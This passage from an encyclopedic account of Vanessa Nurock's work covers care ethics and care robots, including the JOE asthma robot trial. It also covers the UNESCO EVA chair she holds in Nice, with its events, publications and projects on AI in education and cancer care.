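Some care ethicists are more hopeful about robots. The philosopher Aimee van Wynsberghe has argued that designers can use care ethics to decide what a robot should do. In a 2013 article, she compared an autonomous robot that lifts patients with an exoskeleton that a nurse wears. The exoskeleton makes the nurse stronger but keeps the nurse in contact with the patient and able to notice pain or fear. It doesn't need a face that imitates sadness, and it may protect both the nurse's back and the relationship between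 nurse and patient.

*Artificial Intelligence and Robotics in Nursing* (2020) also proposes the ethics of caring as a guide to dividing tasks between machines and nurses. In *Care Norms and Carebots*, Respess (2026) mentions another argument from supporters of care robots, that machines do not become frustrated or burn out. An exhausted parent who has reminded a child about an inhaler twice a day for three years may do it angrily, and leaving the reminders to a robot could improve their relationship.

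Nurock can accept most of this, since she allows that machines can take over some tasks. The disagreement is about robots that appear to have feelings. Van Wynsberghe's example of the exoskeleton does not justify those, and she has written about the risks social robots pose to reciprocity. Someone defending Meyko would need to show that its face and hug help children in ways that a plain reminder does not.

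### Do such machines weaken empathy?

Brons also reports the empirical claim that relationships with machines may interfere with the development of empathy, particularly in children. This does not follow from the conceptual argument. Children have long looked after dolls that feel nothing, which might just as well give them practice in imagining what others feel. A robot that responds may have a different effect, but we can only find out through research on children.

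The best recent trial of a similar device, conducted for another purpose, tested JOE, a robot that uses cartoons to guide children with asthma through their treatment. *THERAPIE DIGITALE JOE* (2026), an opinion from the French national health authority (HAS), reports that researchers randomly assigned children aged 4 to 11 to standard treatment with or without JOE and counted severe asthma attacks over 12 months. The trial did not show that JOE was better than standard treatment alone. A later analysis suggested fewer attacks with JOE among children aged 7 to 11 with more severe asthma, but it was unplanned and the sample was small. HAS nevertheless proposed listing JOE for that group for three years, with any renewal dependent on a new comparative study.

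A separate study of families using JOE in everyday life bears more directly on Nurock's fear that robots will become a lasting part of the household. Families stopped using the robot mainly because the child had learned to manage the treatment alone. This is only modest evidence that a care robot can be temporary, because the study used the manufacturer's own database. HAS would limit prescriptions to 12 months in total.

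HAS also discusses a 2022 review of digital tools for people with asthma, which did not include JOE. Across 16 studies of adults and children, people using such tools took their medicine more reliably, by about 15 percentage points on average. The gain was about 22 points with electronic monitors of medicine use and 12 with text-message reminders. The evidence was low-certainty, but it suggests that a reminder can work without any appearance of affection. This makes it harder to argue that children need a robot with a sad face, and supports Nurock's view that part of taking care can be left to machines.

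Neither JOE study was designed to find out whether the robot affected empathy. To test Nurock's claim, researchers could compare children who use a robot like Meyko with children who get the same reminders from a plain device, and follow both groups for several years. They would also need to measure different kinds of empathy separately, since by Nurock's 2011 account a child could lose one and keep the others. The new study HAS requested will instead look at asthma attacks, medicine use and why families stop.

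## The UNESCO chair in Nice

Since 2020, Nurock has pursued much of her work on care and technology through the UNESCO Chair in the Ethics of the Living and the Artificial, known as EVA from its French initials. A UNESCO chair is a university programme, not a job at UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. UNESCO (2018) defines it as a project and a team that work with the agency on a subject that both it and the university consider a priority. The head of the university signs an agreement with UNESCO's Director-General, and the chairholder leads the team. The scheme began in 1992. UNESCO Chair Salerno's *Unitwin/Unesco chairs* counts more than 830 chairs and other cooperation programmes in over 110 countries.

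### Creation and renewal

A first UNESCO chair agreement lasts four years, and universities can apply to renew it. The Universitat Politècnica de València, for example, has had a chair on cultural heritage since 2013. UNESCO Chair Forum University and Cultural Heritage's *Progress Report for the Renewal of a UNESCO Chair or UNITWIN Network* (2025) covers the chair's activities from May 2021 to June 2025.

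The EVA chair was active by the autumn of 2020. *Le care au coeur de la pandémie* (Nurock and Parizeau, 2022) dates the chair's scientific launch to a colloquium in Paris on 13 November of that year, but Université Côte d'Azur gives 12 October for the same colloquium. The November date is probably right, since Nurock co-edited the book.

Paris 8 was probably the chair's first host. The colloquium's programme, on the Université Paris 8 website, lists Arnaud Regnauld, the university's vice-president for research, as the opening speaker. Université Côte d'Azur's notice of the book, *Le care au coeur de la pandémie* (2022), dates the book's publication to 23 February 2022. The book's list of authors already describes Nurock as a professor in Nice and holder of the chair, so she had moved there at least seven months before the inaugural sessions in September.

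Whether UNESCO has renewed the chair is uncertain. A four-year term from the Paris launch would have ended in late 2024, but a July 2025 conference programme still lists the chair among the event's supporters, which may mean it was renewed. However, the head of the host university signs the agreement, so the move to Nice probably required a new one, which could have started another four-year term in 2021 or 2022. Université Côte d'Azur's overview of the chair gives neither a creation date nor a renewal date.

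### Care during the pandemic

Six of the book's seven chapters come from the Paris colloquium. In their introduction, Nurock and Parizeau describe how people in France applauded care workers at eight every evening during the first lockdown. The health minister, Olivier Véran, called care "a very modern concept", and the government gave the acronym CARE to a committee of experts that advised the president. The editors thought the workers had become more visible without gaining much real recognition, and suspected that politicians were using the word "care" for show.

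In her own chapter, Nurock argues that the public's swings between trust and distrust reflected a crisis of responsibility, and she uses French official statements about masks as an example. One kind of responsibility means pointing out what other people should have done. She contrasts it with relational responsibility, the idea she developed from Young, which includes concern for others. Someone who wears a mask on a bus to protect a stranger takes responsibility in this sense, although they did nothing to cause the pandemic.

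She then considers what attitude to the future this requires. "Enlightened catastrophism", a phrase of Dupuy's, means treating a disaster as certain so that people will act to prevent it. Nurock prefers a "reasoned optimism", which she thinks can show concern for the future without sacrificing the present. In a care home, for example, a manager who thought only of the worst case might ban all visits, while one who also considered the residents' lives now might look for a safe way for a daughter to see her mother. Nurock's approach makes it harder to ignore the harm a ban does, but it doesn't determine how much risk of infection the manager should accept.

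Among the other contributors, Sandra Laugier writes about how politicians continued to undervalue women's work even when everyone could see its importance. The jurist Margo Bernelin asks whether care was really central to the collection of health data during the pandemic. Anne Gonon, who lives in Japan, draws on the aftermath of the Fukushima nuclear accident to argue that the authorities should listen to citizens as well as inform them about risks. Alexandre Gefen traces how "resilience", which became popular in France through psychology, turned into an ideological instrument during the pandemic.

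### Aims and team

The chair covers human, animal and environmental bioethics as well as digital technology and AI. Université Côte d'Azur lists four goals for it: to develop new theoretical tools and re-examine the categories of the living and the artificial; to develop new practices, particularly in clinics; to increase cooperation between researchers, civil society, politicians and businesses, especially between North and South; and to promote pluralism, above all in gender and culture, in the development of technology.

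The chair's three research themes are "freedoms and determinisms", "gender" and "responsibilities". The university does not explain them further in the overview, but the last two closely match subjects Nurock had already written about. The first could include the question of how far genes determine people's lives.

Nurock's team includes people from outside philosophy, whose help she needs to pursue the clinical goal. According to the UNESCO EVA Chair, François Berger is professor of neuro-oncology, the study of brain cancers, at Grenoble University Hospital. He also heads BrainTech, a laboratory that develops technology to explore and treat brain diseases. Christine Noiville, a jurist and CNRS research director, runs an institute of law and philosophy at Université Paris 1, where Laugier is professor of philosophy. Two postdoctoral researchers, Damien Lacroux and Miranda Boldrini, joined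 them for a project on algorithms in cancer care. The partner institutions are the CNRS, the national medical research institute INSERM, Université Côte d'Azur and Paris 1.

### The inaugural sessions

Université Côte d'Azur presented the chair in Nice on 29 and 30 September 2022, almost two years after it began, and wanted to use the occasion to build a network of partners. Nurock had already worked with some of them that March, when Parizeau organised two workshops on AI and responsibility at Université Laval in Quebec. Université Côte d'Azur's *IA and responsibilities* gives smart cities and finance as the two examples. Nurock helped with the first workshop, as did the philosopher Jennifer Ang from Singapore, where several of the speakers also worked.

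The UNESCO EVA Chair's *Program of the EVA Chair presentation* (2022) lists Orio Ikebe, a UNESCO bioethics specialist, and Jeannick Brisswalter, the university's president, as the opening speakers in Nice. The heads of the partner institutions followed. Nurock and Berger then presented the chair, and Nurock and Parizeau led a session on ethics by design, which they had discussed in their 2021 chapter with Chatila. They presented it as a field of study for the chair, which suggests they still saw work to do on the idea.

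On the second morning, Parizeau spoke about health and AI, and the Brazilian philosopher Nythamar de Oliveira spoke about neuroethics. At the same time, in nearby Sophia Antipolis, the computer scientist John Shawe-Taylor lectured on the statistical theory behind machine learning. The event was meant to bring disciplines together, but people could not attend both the philosophy talks and the mathematics lecture.

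### UNESCO's Recommendation and IRCAI

The afternoon's working session was about UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which member states adopted in November 2021. The Recommendation does not bind states as a treaty would, but it sets out values and principles for AI, including human rights, fairness and human oversight, for governments to turn into policy. It also opposes using AI for mass surveillance and social scoring, in which an authority rates people by their behaviour.

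The programme lists two UNESCO staff members, Ikebe and Doaa Abu-Elyounes, as participants, along with Shawe-Taylor and Shigemitsu Toma of Japan's delegation to UNESCO. Ludovic Dibiaggio, the head of a French observatory on the effects of AI, moderated, and Nurock gave the closing remarks. The question was how to make AI more ethical, but the programme does not include the participants' answers.

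Shawe-Taylor directs IRCAI, the International Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence in Ljubljana, Slovenia, which works under UNESCO's auspices but is not part of it. IRCAI's *AI and Ethics* describes how the centre helped prepare the Recommendation by hosting a regional consultation, writing the report on it and helping to combine the feedback from other regions. *AI and Ethics* does not credit Nurock with any of this work, and her documented involvement with the Recommendation begins after its adoption.

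Nurock belongs to IRCAI's ethics working group, whose page gives her name and biography but no title. The group's tasks are to advise the centre on what "ethical by design" means, encourage public debate, and find ways to educate policymakers and citizens. It is also meant to oversee the ethics of all IRCAI's projects, partnerships and funding bids, partly to prevent "ethics washing", the use of ethical language to improve an organisation's image. IRCAI says the debate should use Rawls's reflective equilibrium to adjust theoretical and practical ethics to each other. Nurock had referred to reflective equilibrium in the same way in her 2010 article on nanotechnology, so she may have helped write the text.

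The oversight function is the most demanding of these because it could put the group in conflict with colleagues who want a project to go ahead. IRCAI describes it as a plan and gives no example of a project that the group has changed or stopped. Such an example would be better evidence against ethics washing than a statement of principles.

### AI and education for democracy

Nurock and Shawe-Taylor have also worked together on education. On 28 and 29 September 2023, the chair held an international conference in Nice on AI and education for democracy. Université Côte d'Azur's *Conference AI and Education for Democracy Research* (2023) presents education for democracy as a project that tries out new ideas, rather than a programme that imposes a fixed view of the world. Dafna Feinholz, UNESCO's head of bioethics, had a special session on the first morning. Some talks had less hopeful titles.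 James Katz of Boston University, for example, planned to discuss the damage that classroom AI might do to democratic education, and possible remedies.

In 2024 Nurock and Shawe-Taylor began editing a collection on the same subject in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence for Sustainable Development*, which Université Côte d'Azur describes as ongoing. The journal's first issue includes a short article by Nurock (2024), *"Dare to Think" Education for Democracy with AI*, in English and French. In it, she takes seriously the computer scientist Yann LeCun's suggestion that AI could be a new phase of the Enlightenment, and sets two conditions. AI should preserve and extend human capacities and not "deskill" people. It should also protect cultural and intellectual diversity and avoid what she calls technological colonialism.

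Both conditions seem sensible, but the first is hard to apply without deciding which capacities matter. Every useful tool allows some skill to decline, and few people regret that they can no longer calculate a square root by hand. A pupil who gets an AI system to write her essay loses practice in making an argument. If she writes the essay herself and asks the system for objections, she might get more practice than she would alone. She could use the same system in both cases, so the condition must apply to teachers and pupils as much as to engineers. Nurock allows for this by applying the condition to the use of AI as well as to its design.

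A tutoring system trained mainly on English-language texts might teach mathematics well in a Senegalese school but give a narrow view of history. Nurock's second condition would count against such a system, even if the pupils' marks improved.

In another paper in the issue, *Exploring the Ethics of Generative AI, Education, and Democracy*, Holmes and Zhgenti (2024) are more sceptical about the benefits. They consider the claims that generative AI will personalise learning and save teachers time mostly unsubstantiated, and they ask whether these outcomes would be worth having. Nurock sets out conditions for a good educational system, but Holmes and Zhgenti's question of whether existing systems meet them remains open.

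### Algorithms in cancer care

The chair's most direct link with medicine is MIRACLE, a European project with a grant from ERA PerMed, a funding network for personalised medicine. Polytechnique Insights' *Damien Lacroux* describes its aim as an algorithm to support medical decisions in oncology. Lacroux, a philosopher of science, studies how such algorithms change the position of doctors and patients and who is responsible for what. For example, a patient might want to know why an oncologist chose a different treatment from the one an algorithm recommended. Boldrini approaches the project through care ethics and the philosophy of autonomy.

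This work fits the chair's goal of developing new clinical practices, but an ethical analysis of an algorithm is not yet a new practice. If a hospital had changed how its doctors explain or override the algorithm's advice because of Lacroux's or Boldrini's findings, that would be better evidence, but the public descriptions of their work mention no such change.

Even less is clear about a second project, "CultrIA", which Nurock's chair lists on its website. The name suggests culture and AI (*IA* in French), but it does not show what the project has studied or produced.

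### Care and resilience

On 17 May 2024, as part of the chair's work, Nurock and Laugier held "Futures with care", a symposium in Paris on the state of care ethics in the French-speaking world. According to the programme published by Université Côte d'Azur (2024), Gilligan was to comment on each of the four sessions, which covered the present age of care, the environment, healthcare, and new technologies, and then give the keynote lecture. Catherine Larrère, whom Nurock had honoured with the 2013 volume on multinaturalism, spoke on ecofeminism. Boldrini discussed MIRACLE, and Nurock asked whether AI "with care" might require people to rethink relationships.

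Nurock organised a conference at the Sorbonne on 3 and 4 July 2025 with the chair's support. Université Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne's *Care & Resilience* warns of a political backlash against the values and practices of care, and asks how care can resist it. Gefen had criticised the word "resilience" in the pandemic book, which made it an awkward choice. The organisers acknowledged that the term comes partly from physics, where it describes a metal's resistance to shock, and that it may hide how people become resilient. Pascale Molinier, another contributor to the book, asked in her talk whether to abandon the idea. The philosopher Frédéric Worms asked whether care's moment had passed.

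Nurock spoke on resilience and healthcare in an era of new technologies, and Boldrini, who had moved to Nantes by then, presented insights from MIRACLE. This appears to be the chair's most recent documented event. Nurock has continued to speak elsewhere. ULB, the French-speaking university in Brussels, lists her in a round table on justice and care on 22 June 2026 in its published programme for a colloquium on Patricia Paperman's work.
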